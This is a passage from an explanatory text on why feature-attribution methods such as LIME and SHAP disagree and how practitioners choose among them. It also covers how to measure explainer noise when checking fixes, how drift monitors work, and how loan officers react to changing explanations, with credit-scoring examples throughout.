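Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and financial companies in the United States. According to the study's 2024 journal version, 22 of them (88%) almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. They typically read the top five to ten features, and they paid attention to four kinds of difference:

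| What differs between the explanations | Data scientists who cared about it |
|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 84% |
| Whether a top feature raises or lowers the prediction | 76% |
| The order of the top features | 72% |
| Which of two features of interest ranks higher, such as salary and credit score | 64% |

Almost none of them compared the attributions themselves. All but one said that the numbers from different methods aren't directly comparable.

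The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast a neural network's output changes with each input. They increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Their results therefore reflect disagreement between methods, with little explainer noise.

In a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which features made the top five, but that isn't very informative because two random lists of five features out of seven share 71% of their entries on average.

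Disagreement was worse on news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top eleven positions held the same word. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, sharing 95% of their top features, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001 on the same photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same predefined regions of each photograph, while the gradient methods scored single pixels, so the choice of features probably explains part of the contrast.

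### How people choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendant data and asked which one they would rely on. Thirteen came from universities and twelve from industry, and about half had taken part in the interviews. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and a method called Gradient times Input 7.0% of the time. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". They gave three main kinds of reason:

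- One method was better in itself, because of its theory or because its paper was newer (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data (23%).

Participants couldn't query the model, so they had little other evidence for choosing between explanations. But they described making the choice in similar ways in their daily work. Of the 14 who had seen explanations conflict at work, seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model. The study's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc rules or are unsure, is based on 12 of these 14 people.

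A more recent survey suggests that the problem matters to practitioners, though they seldom ask about it in public. *From Questions to Insights* (Roy, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) examined 663 questions about explanation tools on the programming forum Stack Overflow and surveyed 52 practitioners. Only 14 of the questions (2.1%) concerned disagreement between explanations. Yet 22 of the practitioners rated disagreement extremely severe, more than gave that rating to any other problem, and 19 said it was the problem that had affected them most. Another 14 rated it mild or not severe at all.

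The gap may exist partly because people ask forums about errors they can describe, and two conflicting lists don't produce an error message. *Exploring the black box* (Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) found that troubleshooting was the largest category of questions about explainable AI on three such forums, at 38%. Roy and colleagues suggest that people first struggle to get the tools running and only then notice that the answers conflict.

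They also asked survey respondents for one change that would make the tools easier to use. Consistency came third, with 15.4% of respondents, after easier installation (23.1%) and better visualisation (17.3%). It was a leading request, but not the majority view reported in the paper's abstract. The "disagreement" category is also fairly broad. One of its examples is a forum question about whether a neural network and a random forest should rank variables the same way, and there may be good reasons for two different models to rank them differently.

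People still often choose an explanation method for convenience. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 53% had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. 44% evaluated the explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, and the same share said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

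Many users also don't understand what explanation scores mean. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 197 data scientists charts from either SHAP or an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 55% did not understand it at all. People who don't know what a score measures are poorly placed to judge why two scores differ, but the study did not test how people choose between methods because each participant saw only one tool.

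### Why the habits fail

A good theory shows that a method computes what it is meant to compute, but the engineer may need something else. KernelSHAP has a sound theoretical basis, yet in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments SHAP performed close to random guessing at identifying which features most affected the output near a given input. A paper's publication date is even weaker evidence that its method meets the engineer's need. The rule that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data can't help an engineer choose between the two when they disagree.

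Choosing by intuition is worse when the aim is to find a fault, because faults are often things nobody expected. The engineer can imagine why online applicants might default more often, while a branch code seems to have nothing to do with repayment. If she trusts the list that seems more sensible, she will reject the explanation that revealed the leak. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge has the same weakness, because experts know about borrowers, not about the model.

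*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns of this as confirmation bias, noting that data scientists who have spent a long time on a model are more inclined to accept explanations that match their beliefs. People can also rationalize almost any ranking of features. Kaur and colleagues showed about half of their participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. One of them wrote about a rearranged chart that the person's education, full-time job and marriage implied a high income, "which makes actual sense".

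An alternative, trusting whatever several methods agree on, works only if the methods can fail independently. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at points around the input. If an engineer took the majority result from these two and LIME, two of the three results would come from nearly the same calculation. LIME and KernelSHAP also share assumptions. If both score the same regions of an image, and one region merges a small watermark with the background, neither can score the watermark separately.

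Analyses can also agree because they share faulty data. In another part of their study, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists explore a table of incomes containing planted errors. The researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model associated that age with high income. One participant compared average ages, saw the same pattern and concluded: "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" Both analyses had accurately reflected the planted error. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed the problem.

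Some conflicts don't need to be resolved, because SHAP and LIME measure different things and can both be correct even when they give a feature opposite signs. Suppose that in a linear model with independent features, each extra 1,000 of income lowers the predicted default probability by 0.005. For an applicant who earns 20,000 when the average is 40,000, SHAP gives income an attribution of $-0.005\times(20-40)=+0.10$, because earning less than average raises the prediction. LIME without quartile binning gives income a negative coefficient, because the prediction falls as income rises. Three-quarters of the data scientists in the interviews cared about such differences in direction, but choosing between these two explanations would mean discarding a correct one.

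### Rerunning until the answer is welcome

The engineer can also get a preferred answer from a single method, without intending to cheat. Suppose again that application channel reaches the top three in 30% of KernelSHAP runs and branch code in the other 70%. A colleague already suspects the website, so application channel would be a welcome answer. The engineer runs the explainer, sees branch code, finds it odd and tries another seed. The chance that at least one of five runs shows application channel is

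$$1-0.7^5\approx 0.83.$$

If she stops as soon as it appears and reports only that run, she will report a minority result 83% of the time, compared with 16% under a majority vote. Even one extra run, made only when the first list looks wrong, raises the chance of reporting it from 30% to 51%.

Rarer features are also within reach:

| Share of runs that show the feature | Chance of seeing it in five runs | Chance of seeing it in ten runs |
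|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |

She can vary the method and the background as well as the seed. Two methods, two backgrounds and five seeds make 20 lists. If each list had an independent 5% chance of containing a given feature, there would be a 64% chance that at least one contained it. Each list would come from a respectable method with reasonable settings, and a reader who saw only one list could not tell that she had selected it from 20.

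People can do the same with the choice of model. For each of 23 datasets, *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) took the feature that SHAP ranked most important in a random forest, then used a program to search for other models that predicted at least as well but in which that feature fell below the top three. The program found one within an hour for 15 of the datasets, and within six minutes for 14 of those. The paper presents no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. Its simulations suggest that the search works only if other features share some information with the original top feature, as the account manager's name might with branch code.

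### Fixing the rules before looking

It is hard to detect afterwards that someone selected an explanation because it suited them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell a rejected applicant what would have led to approval. It defines such an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under a criterion fixed independently of the results. In one example, a lender starts with a standard criterion, changing the fewest fields, and the best explanation changes the applicant's income and gender. To avoid mentioning gender, the lender looks at the candidates and then switches to another standard criterion, the smallest overall distance. An explanation that leaves gender unchanged now ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044.

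Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to recognise such a choice. They recommend reproducible procedures with less room for discretion. This applies equally to attributions, where the choice of seed gives the lender even more options. The engineer should write down the following before she looks at any explanation of the prediction in dispute:

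1. The question she wants to answer.
2. The trained model, the method and its settings, including the background data, the number of samples and how many top features she will read.
3. The number of runs and their seeds, for example seeds 1 to 25.
4. The rule for naming a suspect, and which results will count as undecided.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists similar choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, including seeds, sample sizes and ways of combining runs.

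The question largely determines the method. Krishna and colleagues also recommend starting from the goal of the explanation. For the lender, the choices might be:

| Question | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| Why is this prediction higher than average? | SHAP with background rows from all applicants |
| Why is it higher than for approved borrowers? | SHAP with background rows from approved borrowers |
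| How would it respond to a slightly higher income? | LIME without quartile binning, in a narrow neighbourhood, or a direct change of income |
| Would it differ at another branch? | A direct change of branch code |

Choosing the method that scores best on faithfulness is better than choosing by habit, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that different faithfulness tests measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same method. An engineer should therefore choose the test in advance as well.

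The rule for undecided results needs some arithmetic. Suppose the two fields competing for third place are exactly tied. Each then appears in half of all runs on average, and a majority vote would still name one of them. A stricter rule names a field only if it wins clearly:

| Runs | Appearances needed | Names a field although they are tied | Names branch code if its true share is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
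| 25 | 18 | 4% | 51% |
| 50 | 33 | 3% | 78% |
| 100 | 61 | 4% | 98% |

With 25 runs, the rule leaves the cause undecided about half the time even though branch code leads by 70% to 30%, but it names the wrong field only about twice in 100,000 attempts. When the result is undecided, the engineer should investigate both fields, since changing each one in the model takes little effort. She shouldn't keep adding runs until one field passes, because if the fields are actually tied, each check gives one of them another chance to pass by luck. If she may want more runs, she should specify in the plan when she will add them and how many.

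She should also report every run. "Branch code 17 times, application channel 8 times" lets a colleague see how close the result was.

Fixed rules can get in the way of debugging, which often starts with only a vague suspicion. The engineer can explore with one group of applicants, then write the plan and apply it to a different group. If she later finds a bad setting, such as the SHAP library's limit of ten features, she should correct it, note the change and repeat all the runs.

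### Combining explanations or keeping the conflict visible

Some participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues wanted to combine the conflicting explanations. This is well justified when the runs estimate the same quantity, as KernelSHAP runs do if they differ only in their seeds and random background samples. Averaging them reduces noise and gives the engineer one result instead of 25 to choose from.

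Combining different methods is harder to justify. Their attributions have different meanings, so an average of the two has no clear meaning of its own. In the income example, it would mix a positive share of the gap from the average with a negative slope. Averaging ranks avoids the problem of units but can hide the reason for the conflict:

| Field | Rank in KernelSHAP | Rank in LIME | Mean rank |
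|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment history | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Income | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Branch code | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Application channel | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Income now ranks third, although neither method placed it in the top three. Both suspect features are gone, and the new list looks reasonable.

For debugging, it is usually better to keep the two lists separate and investigate any field near the top of either. The engineer would then test both branch code and application channel. This produces more false alarms, and their number grows with every method she adds, so she should include a method only if it answers a question she has. One of the practitioners surveyed by Roy and colleagues wanted tools to "acknowledge disagreements and guide users in selecting reliable explanations". An engineer has time to follow up a disagreement, but a loan officer deciding one application may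 need it presented differently.

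## Checking a fix or a retrained model

The engineer has confirmed that branch code leaks the outcome. She rebuilds the training table so that every loan carries the branch code from the day of the application, retrains the model and runs KernelSHAP again on the applicant with the odd prediction. The attribution of branch code was 0.12 before the fix and is 0.08 now. (She doesn't expect zero, because some branches may really serve riskier borrowers.)

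If a feature's attribution falls after a repair, the repair may be the cause, but so may explainer noise or variation from retraining. This makes a before-and-after comparison harder to interpret than a single explanation. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.03, an attribution of 0.12 is four times its noise, while a fall of 0.04 is only slightly larger than the noise in one run and includes noise from both.

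If the background rows come from the training table, the repair may have changed them too. The engineer can keep this from affecting the comparison by explaining both models against the same background rows, with branch codes from the day of the application.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the amount by which attributions move when only the explainer's seed changes. She can measure it before she looks at the new model:

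1. Choose the applicants, the explainer's settings and the quantity to compare, such as the change in branch code's attribution or in the top three features.
2. Run the explainer on the old model with several seeds and compare every pair of runs.
3. Take a high percentile of these differences, such as the 95th, as the limit.
4. Explain the new model with the same settings, compare it with the old one, and count only changes beyond the limit.

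The before-and-after comparison and the comparison used to measure noise have to use the same kind of value, either single runs or averages of the same number of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.03, 95% of pairs of single runs differ by less than 0.083, so a fall of 0.04 is well within the noise. For averages of 13 runs, 95% of pairs differ by less than 0.023, so the same fall is larger than the noise. Five runs give only ten pairs, which is too few to estimate a 95th percentile for one applicant. Estimating it would take more runs or pooling pairs from many applicants.

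This procedure accounts only for noise from the explainer. If the fix involved retraining, she also has to rerun the old training setup on the old data several times, changing only the training seed, and measure how much the attributions differ between those models.

### The before-and-after calculation

Suppose she trains $m$ models on each side of the fix and explains each one $n$ times. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of a single run and $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation that retraining adds per model. If all the errors are independent, a difference $\Delta$ between the two averages amounts to

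$$z=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{2}{m}\left(\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n}+\sigma_t^2\right)}}$$

standard deviations. With $\Delta=0.04$ and $\sigma_e=0.03$, the results are:

| Retraining variation $\sigma_t$ | Models per side | Runs per model | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ignored | 1 | 13 | 3.4 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 13 | 1.1 |
| 0.025 | 1 | Unlimited | 1.1 |
| 0.025 | 13 | 1 | 2.6 |
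| 0.025 | 13 | 13 | 3.9 |

A difference of 0.9 standard deviations or more turns up by chance in about a third of comparisons, so comparing single runs gives almost no evidence. Averaging 13 runs on each side makes the difference look conclusive only if variation from retraining is ignored. With that variation included, even unlimited runs give a difference of only 1.1 standard deviations, because they just measure the same two models more precisely. Explaining 13 retrained models once each gives far better evidence than explaining one model 13 times. For a table with twelve fields, the extra training may also take less computation than the extra explanations.

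The row that applies depends on what she wants to know. The 3.4 is good evidence that this particular new model gives branch code a lower attribution than the old one. That may be enough if the lender is about to deploy the model. But it doesn't show that the repair caused the drop, and next year's retraining could bring the attribution back up.

Explaining more applicants doesn't replace training more models, because every applicant's explanation comes from the same two models and shares their peculiarities. The usual summary, the mean absolute attribution over many applicants, can also mislead, because positive and negative noise can't cancel after absolute values are taken. If branch code had a true attribution of zero for everyone, single runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 would still give a mean absolute attribution of about 0.024, making a perfect repair look incomplete. Averaging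 13 runs per applicant before taking absolute values reduces this to 0.007.

She can reduce the explainer noise with less computation by using the same seeds and background rows for both models. Both explanations then share much of their error, which cancels when she subtracts one from the other. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.8, even a single run per model would put the difference at 2.1 standard deviations instead of 0.9 (again ignoring retraining). She should repeat this with several seeds and judge the result by the spread of the paired differences. The ordinary noise floor would be too strict because it comes from runs with different seeds.

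Even if the branch code's attribution has really fallen, the leak can remain if the account manager's name also carries it. She should therefore also compare the sum of the two fields' attributions and repeat the direct test on several retrained models, changing both fields together.

### A noise floor in practice

Patel used a noise floor to test whether grouping ages into bins changes explanations. The model was a random forest of 200 trees, trained on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel froze the model to rule out variation from retraining, then explained its predictions for the same 120 people before and after replacing each age with the midpoint of its bin. The test covered six ways of binning, using three, five or ten bins that were either equally wide or held about equal numbers of people. For each person and condition, Patel ran KernelSHAP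 three times and LIME five times.

The table compares the typical change in the attribution for age with the typical change between two runs on unbinned ages. A SHAP change counts as large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the noise.

| Bins | KernelSHAP change relative to noise | LIME change relative to noise | Large SHAP change, same predicted class | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
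| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 94% | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 73% | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 90% | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 85% | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 45% | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. LIME's attributions also changed in the other four, so without the noise floor Patel would have seen six apparent effects instead of two. Even those two depend on the scale, because when Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the total, LIME's change clearly exceeded its floor only with three equally wide bins.

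The change can be a tenth of the noise because each before-and-after pair shared a seed, which cancelled most of the noise, while the noise floor came from comparing runs with different seeds. Patel therefore doesn't conclude that binning had no effect on LIME. The effect was too small for someone comparing two ordinary runs to notice.

Engineers usually check a pipeline change by confirming that accuracy and decisions have stayed about the same, but this tells them little about the explanations. The model's AUC on held-out records was 0.914 with the original ages and at least 0.909 with binned ones. Yet between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

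The rankings barely moved. In every condition the typical person kept the same top three features, and the median rank correlation with the original ordering was at least 0.979. At first this seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, who found different top-three features in 24% to 49% of run pairs for one kind of neural network. There are several reasons why both results can hold:

- Patel altered one field. With the coarsest binning, the typical change in age's attribution was about 0.02, enough to move age by at least one place for 80% of people but seldom enough to disturb the leading features. A new background sample, which Hwang and colleagues drew for every run, moves the attributions of all fields at once.
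- Patel reported the median overlap. If the top three changed in 49% of comparisons, the median would still show no change.
- The models and datasets differ, and near-ties among the top features may be more common in some than in others.

The first point also affects the noise floor. Patel describes a single background of 40 rows, so the floor seems to reflect only KernelSHAP's random choice of coalitions. If every run drew new background rows, the floor would probably be higher, and the smallest effects, now 2.4 and 3.4 times the noise, might not exceed it. A lender whose live system redraws the background therefore can't rely on these ratios.

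Patel notes a more basic limitation, which is that binning also changes the age the model receives, and a test on a frozen model can't separate that effect from the explainer's response to the new representation. For SHAP, age's attribution tended to change more where the predicted probability had moved more. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any shift in the prediction must change at least one of them, whereas LIME can absorb a shift in the intercept of its fitted line. SHAP's stronger response therefore doesn't prove that it is less reliable.

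The study covers one field, one dataset and one kind of model. Patel also trained a second forest on binned ages, and the attributions changed about twice as much as in the frozen model with five bins. But this test changed both the representation and the model, as the lender's repair does, and one retrained forest isn't enough to tell how much of the extra change came from retraining.

### How much retraining changes the attributions

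In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) tested how much retraining alone can change explanations. They trained 500 neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the random starting weights, and compared the networks' explanations of the same record. The explanations were plain gradients, not LIME or SHAP. As a baseline, they measured how similar a single network's explanations of two different records were.

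| Dataset | Top-five overlap, same record in two networks | Top-five overlap, two records in one network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 20% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 55% |
| Census income | 83% | 46% |

On German Credit, two networks trained in the same way agreed on little more than one of the five most important features for the same applicant. Their explanations were hardly more alike than explanations for two different applicants. The dataset has only 800 records, and the networks also disagreed more about the predictions than on the larger datasets. Retraining with the same starting weights but one training record replaced or removed gave an overlap of only 49%. Explanations were more stable on the larger datasets, but the baseline comparison between different people shows that some of this agreement arises only because the same features matter for nearly everyone.

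A retrained model may approve and reject the same applicants as its predecessor for quite different reasons. Black and colleagues prove that for any classifier with two classes, another can assign exactly the same classes but have almost any gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes.

Some kinds of model give more stable explanations than others when retrained. In the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief, the top-five rankings from different training runs had a similarity of only 0.38 for a neural network, compared with at least 0.76 for the tree models. These rankings were averaged, and explanations of single shipments could vary more.

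Switching to another type of model as part of a fix can itself change the explanations. Balfaqih and Arief compared six types of model whose accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Even after averaging over the training runs, their top-five lists had a mean similarity of 0.44, and one pair scored 0.11. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP attributions can disagree even between models that make the same predictions, and warns that a tree-based model and a linear one may point the same person towards different ways of changing the outcome. If the lender repairs the leak and moves to logistic regression in the same release, it can't conclude that the repair caused the new attributions. It should first retrain the old type of model on the repaired table.

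### Selective ensembles

Black and colleagues also propose a remedy called a selective ensemble, a group of models trained with different seeds that vote on each record. The ensemble abstains unless a statistical test shows that the leading class beat the runner-up by more than chance would explain.

At the 5% level, an ensemble of ten models answers only if at least nine agree. An ensemble of five always abstains, because five fair coin tosses would all land the same way 6.25% of the time. When an ensemble answers, there is at most a 5% chance that its answer differs from the most common prediction over all possible training runs. In the experiments, no two ensembles of ten or more models gave conflicting answers on any test record. Ensembles of ten abstained on 3.9% of the Taiwanese Credit applicants and 29% of the German Credit applicants, while ensembles of twenty abstained on 2.3% and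 16.5%. A lender could send the applicants without an answer to a loan officer.

The guarantee covers predictions but not attributions. Black and colleagues averaged the attributions of the models in each ensemble and found that explanations became more alike as the ensembles grew. On average, ensembling roughly doubled agreement on their main measures, and abstaining improved it further where many records were unstable.

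With a fixed background, averaging several models' SHAP attributions gives exactly the attributions for a model that outputs their average prediction. So the averaged explanation is correct if the lender uses the average prediction to make decisions. If the lender deploys only one of the models, the averaged explanation shows what the training recipe tends to produce, but it may misdescribe the deployed model.

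Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, give a formula for how many models such an average needs. Each model trains on a random part of the data with its own seed. To keep the chance that two repetitions differ by 0.1 or more on one applicant's predicted probability to at most 10%, the number of models must be at least

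$$V=\frac{\log(2/0.1)}{0.1^2}\left(4v^2+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot0.1\right),$$

where $v^2$ is the variance of a single model's prediction. In the worst case, $v^2=1/4$, this comes to 320 models. If single predictions had a standard deviation of 0.05, 23 would be enough. Williams and Schuler expect the formula to overstate the number in practice. Like the guarantee for selective ensembles, it applies to predictions, so the engineer still has to measure how far the attributions vary.

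### Monitors for attribution drift

After deployment, the lender wants a warning if the model begins to rely on a suspicious field again. A drop in accuracy shows up late because loans take months to default. Google Cloud cites this kind of delay as a reason to monitor attributions, and credit lending is one of its examples. A monitor compares recent attributions with a baseline and raises an alert when they differ too much.

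Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), compares rankings. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* defines the score as

$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature in place $i$ of the training-data ranking, $f'_i$ is the feature in place $i$ of the live-data ranking, and $a$ is a feature's attribution in the training data. A score of 1 means the order is unchanged. Clarify raises an alert below 0.90. In AWS's example of a college admissions model, the ranking of three features reverses and the score is 0.69.

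A lender might have average attributions in the training data of 0.200 for payment history, 0.060 for income, 0.055 for savings, 0.050 for loan size and 0.010 for branch code. The formula then gives:

| Change in the live ranking | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Income, savings and loan size reverse their order | 0.99 | No |
| Branch code rises from fifth place to second | 0.96 | No |
| Branch code rises from fifth place to first | 0.72 | Yes |

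The first row shows the kind of reshuffling that noise produces among near-ties, which rightly doesn't affect the score. But branch code's rise to second place doesn't affect the score either, because the score uses the features' old attributions and not the size of the new ones. The engineer should also track branch code's own attribution.

AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor, which runs these checks, to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can still use it. Classmethod (2026) lists Clarify among the services that closed to new customers on the same date. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements and mentions attribution drift among the things they cover, but its instructions and default thresholds are for input data drift and model quality.

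Google's model monitoring service, formerly part of Vertex AI and now moving to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, has two versions. Version 1 is generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. It measures how far each feature's recent distribution is from a baseline, with a default alert threshold of 0.3, and can also monitor the distributions of attributions. Version 2, still in preview, tracks SHAP values. Users set its thresholds for each feature, and a Google Cloud code example uses 0.01 and 0.02.

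The explainer behind these monitors also adds noise. Google approximates Shapley values from random orderings of the features, and the user sets the number of orderings, from 1 to 50. In the earlier example with two fields, one ordering gives branch code an attribution of 0.30 or 0.40, never the correct 0.35. With 50 orderings, the standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.007. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that attributions "could change dramatically" when the user raises this number. If someone raises it after recording the baseline, the monitor may report drift even though neither the model nor the borrowers have changed. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists common causes of drift, such as changes in data sources or in the mix of users, but not explainer noise.

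Averaging over thousands of applicants removes most of this noise, but not the error from a shared background sample. Suppose the lender builds its own monitor that draws new background rows for each job, causing branch code's average attribution to vary between jobs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The averages from two jobs on identical data would then differ by more than 0.01 about 48% of the time. A threshold of 0.01 would be useless unless the lender reused the same background rows.

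Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the lender tests twelve fields a day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect 18 false alarms in 30 days. Even if it divided the 5% among the twelve fields (the Bonferroni correction), it would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in the month, assuming the tests were independent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring of input data and found that this correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made real drift harder to detect. One common measure, the population stability index, gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 records per batch. The study describes the risk of alarm fatigue, when engineers start to ignore alerts or switch them off. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, lists alert fatigue and the difficulty of telling real shifts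 from noise among the remaining problems.

The lender can also use a noise floor to set the monitor's alert threshold. Before switching on alerts, the engineer runs the monitoring job many times on the same day's applications, changing only what would vary between real jobs, and sets the threshold above nearly all of the resulting scores. She then puts the leaked branch codes back into a copy of those applications and checks that the monitor raises an alert. If it doesn't, the explanations are too noisy for the monitor to detect the leak, and she needs a more stable explainer before relying on it. When the monitor raises an alert in live use, she should rerun the job with new seeds before anyone retrains the model.

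## Showing explanations to human reviewers

The engineer can rerun an explainer many times, but the loan officer usually sees one list of reasons per application before deciding. Suppose again that loan size and payment history always fill the top two places, while branch code comes third in 70% of runs and application channel in the other 30%. If two officers open the same application and the system runs the explainer separately for each, their third reasons will differ 42% of the time. When they differ, only one officer has grounds to question the prediction, and neither knows that the other saw a different list.

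An officer who sees each application once has no second explanation to compare with the first, so this noise could affect decisions without anyone noticing. Officers who do notice it, perhaps after reopening a file, may stop trusting the explanations or the model. Researchers have studied both possibilities, though mostly with deliberate changes rather than reruns of the same explainer.

### Changed reasons after an update

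Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested how people react when a model's explanations change but its predictions don't. Crowd workers judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. For each mushroom, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and its top two features according to SHAP, and gave a final answer. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers told them that the model was being updated. Everyone then saw the same second set of mushrooms with the same predictions, but the explanations came from one of three retrained models. On average, these explanations shared 100%, 60% or 10% of their top two features with the old model's explanations for the same mushrooms.

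Among the 361 participants with valid data, those who saw changed reasons reported only about 0.2 standard deviations more change than the others. They followed the model just as often, and their stated trust didn't differ reliably.

Few people know much about mushrooms, so Wang and Yin repeated the experiment with loan applications, using 394 participants in one version and 412 in another. A pilot survey had shown which fields people consider relevant to default (loan amount, income and credit score) and which they don't (the applicant's state, the month of the loan and the month of the first credit account). In one version, the old model gave irrelevant reasons and the update replaced them with relevant ones. In the other, the update did the reverse. The table compares people whose reasons changed almost completely with people whose reasons stayed the same, in standard deviations:

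| Outcome | Reasons became more sensible | Reasons became less sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived change in the reasons | +0.42 | No reliable effect |
| How often people followed the model | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Stated trust | +0.27 | −0.20 |
| Satisfaction | +0.38 | −0.39 |

The confidence intervals for stated trust barely include zero. The effects were clearer among the 120 of 412 participants who had correctly answered three questions about the old model, at about half a standard deviation in each direction. Only these participants reliably noticed when the reasons became less sensible.

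So people's stated trust depended on whether the reasons matched what they already believed, even though the predictions were no better or worse. If an update brought branch code into the top reasons, the lender's officers might say they trusted the model less but still approve and reject the same applicants. They would probably welcome an update that only moved branch code from third place to fourth, because they see just the top three reasons.

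The experiments tested an announced update. Wang and Yin chose cases in which the old model repeatedly gave the same three pairs of reasons, so that participants could learn them and notice a change. An officer who gets noisy explanations has no announcement and no fixed pattern to learn. Wang and Yin suggest that their effects are close to an upper limit because the changes were so obvious, and noise would presumably be harder to spot.

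However, noise may still have changed individual decisions. The study measured how often people followed the model on average, which can stay constant if some decisions shift toward the model and others shift away from it. The reasons also didn't reveal any fault that a participant could act on, whereas branch code would reveal one to an officer who knew how the lender records it.

### Fluctuating explanations and little attention

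Wang, Zhou and colleagues addressed noise more directly in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*. They asked 30 people, recruited through their social networks, to predict students' performance levels using LIME explanations. Participants saw a student's record change slightly twice, with a new explanation each time. The explanation's weights barely changed in the stable version, while the researchers simulated large changes in the unstable version. Participants then predicted a new student's performance level.

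Participants reported about the same level of trust in both versions. "Behaviour-based trust" was significantly higher with the stable explanations, but the researchers measured it as the share of appropriate decisions, so someone who distrusted the system and decided well alone would also score high. The more natural reading is that fluctuating explanations led to worse decisions without making people more suspicious. That would be the worst combination for a lender, but the evidence is thin because each person made only two decisions per version and the researchers created the fluctuations themselves instead of rerunning LIME.

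In another part of the same study, participants did about equally well with accurate explanations and with ones the researchers had altered to highlight the wrong features. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, cites older work in which people trusted inaccurate systems even when the explanations were nonsensical. But Wang and Yin cite a 2019 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people judged a system to be more accurate when its explanations matched human reasoning.

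These findings are compatible if people judge explanations by how plausible they look. A noisy or even random explanation can easily look plausible in a loan application, where most fields have some connection to repayment. A program that picked three of the lender's twelve fields at random would leave out branch code 75% of the time, and the officer would then see three ordinary-looking reasons.

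Hunsicker and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people catch a wrong output. They gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants, with a computer-generated suitability rating for each. Three ratings were accurate and three were far too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features had influenced the rating. For the inaccurate ratings, the charts contained errors that participants could find by checking the CV, such as a negative bar for English skills when the applicant was fluent.

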